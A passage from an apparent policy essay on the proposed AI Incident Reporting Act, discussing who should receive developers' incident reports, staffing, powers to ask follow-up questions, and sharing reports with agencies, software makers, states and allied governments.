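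The separation of roles is still worth copying. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Secretary of Commerce would write the rules, receive the reports and impose the fines. The Secretary could have CAISSI, whose parent agency is not a regulator, read the reports and have a different office impose the fines. Engineers could then discuss an ambiguous result with other technical people, and the enforcement office would step in only if a developer withheld something.

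### What the recipient needs

The recipient needs staff who can tell whether a result is real. IAPS budgeted $400,000 a year for each staff member and recommended special hiring powers and flexible pay. The coordinator it proposed would check whether a developer had described a test correctly and choose the right defenders. Those defenders, such as a government laboratory that could test a claim about a pathogen, would supply most of the specialist knowledge.

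Officials also need to be able to ask questions, since a report will rarely cover everything they want to know. Voluntary answers may not be enough. Wei and Heim describe how car makers gave American safety investigators misleading and confusing responses. One company denied there was a safety defect and later recalled its cars for the same problem.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would let the Secretary demand records and testimony only to check compliance with the reporting rules. It is unclear whether an official could use that power to learn more about a capability that had been properly reported. The Secretary could partly fix this by regulating what reports must contain. It would be simpler for Congress to allow follow-up questions about any reported finding, with a deadline for answers.

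Finally, the recipient needs permission to share reports. The bill would let the Secretary pass them to other federal agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement, and the limits on use would also apply to those agencies. The Secretary would also have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report about an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. But the sharing clause does not mention software makers, DNA synthesis firms or foreign governments. In the contractor's case, the most important defender is the software's maker, so the bill should expressly let the Secretary give the maker the information it needs to fix the flaw.

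Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict how state agencies share the assessments that developers submit about internal use, even though the federal government would normally lead on a national security threat. A warning could therefore stay with a state office that has no power to respond to it.

Allies will soon hold useful information too. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU under suitable agreements. The United States should negotiate such an agreement before it needs one, and a similar one with the UK for unpublished test results. These agreements should let the country that supplied a report decide who else may see it, because developers will be less candid if they can't tell who might see their reports.
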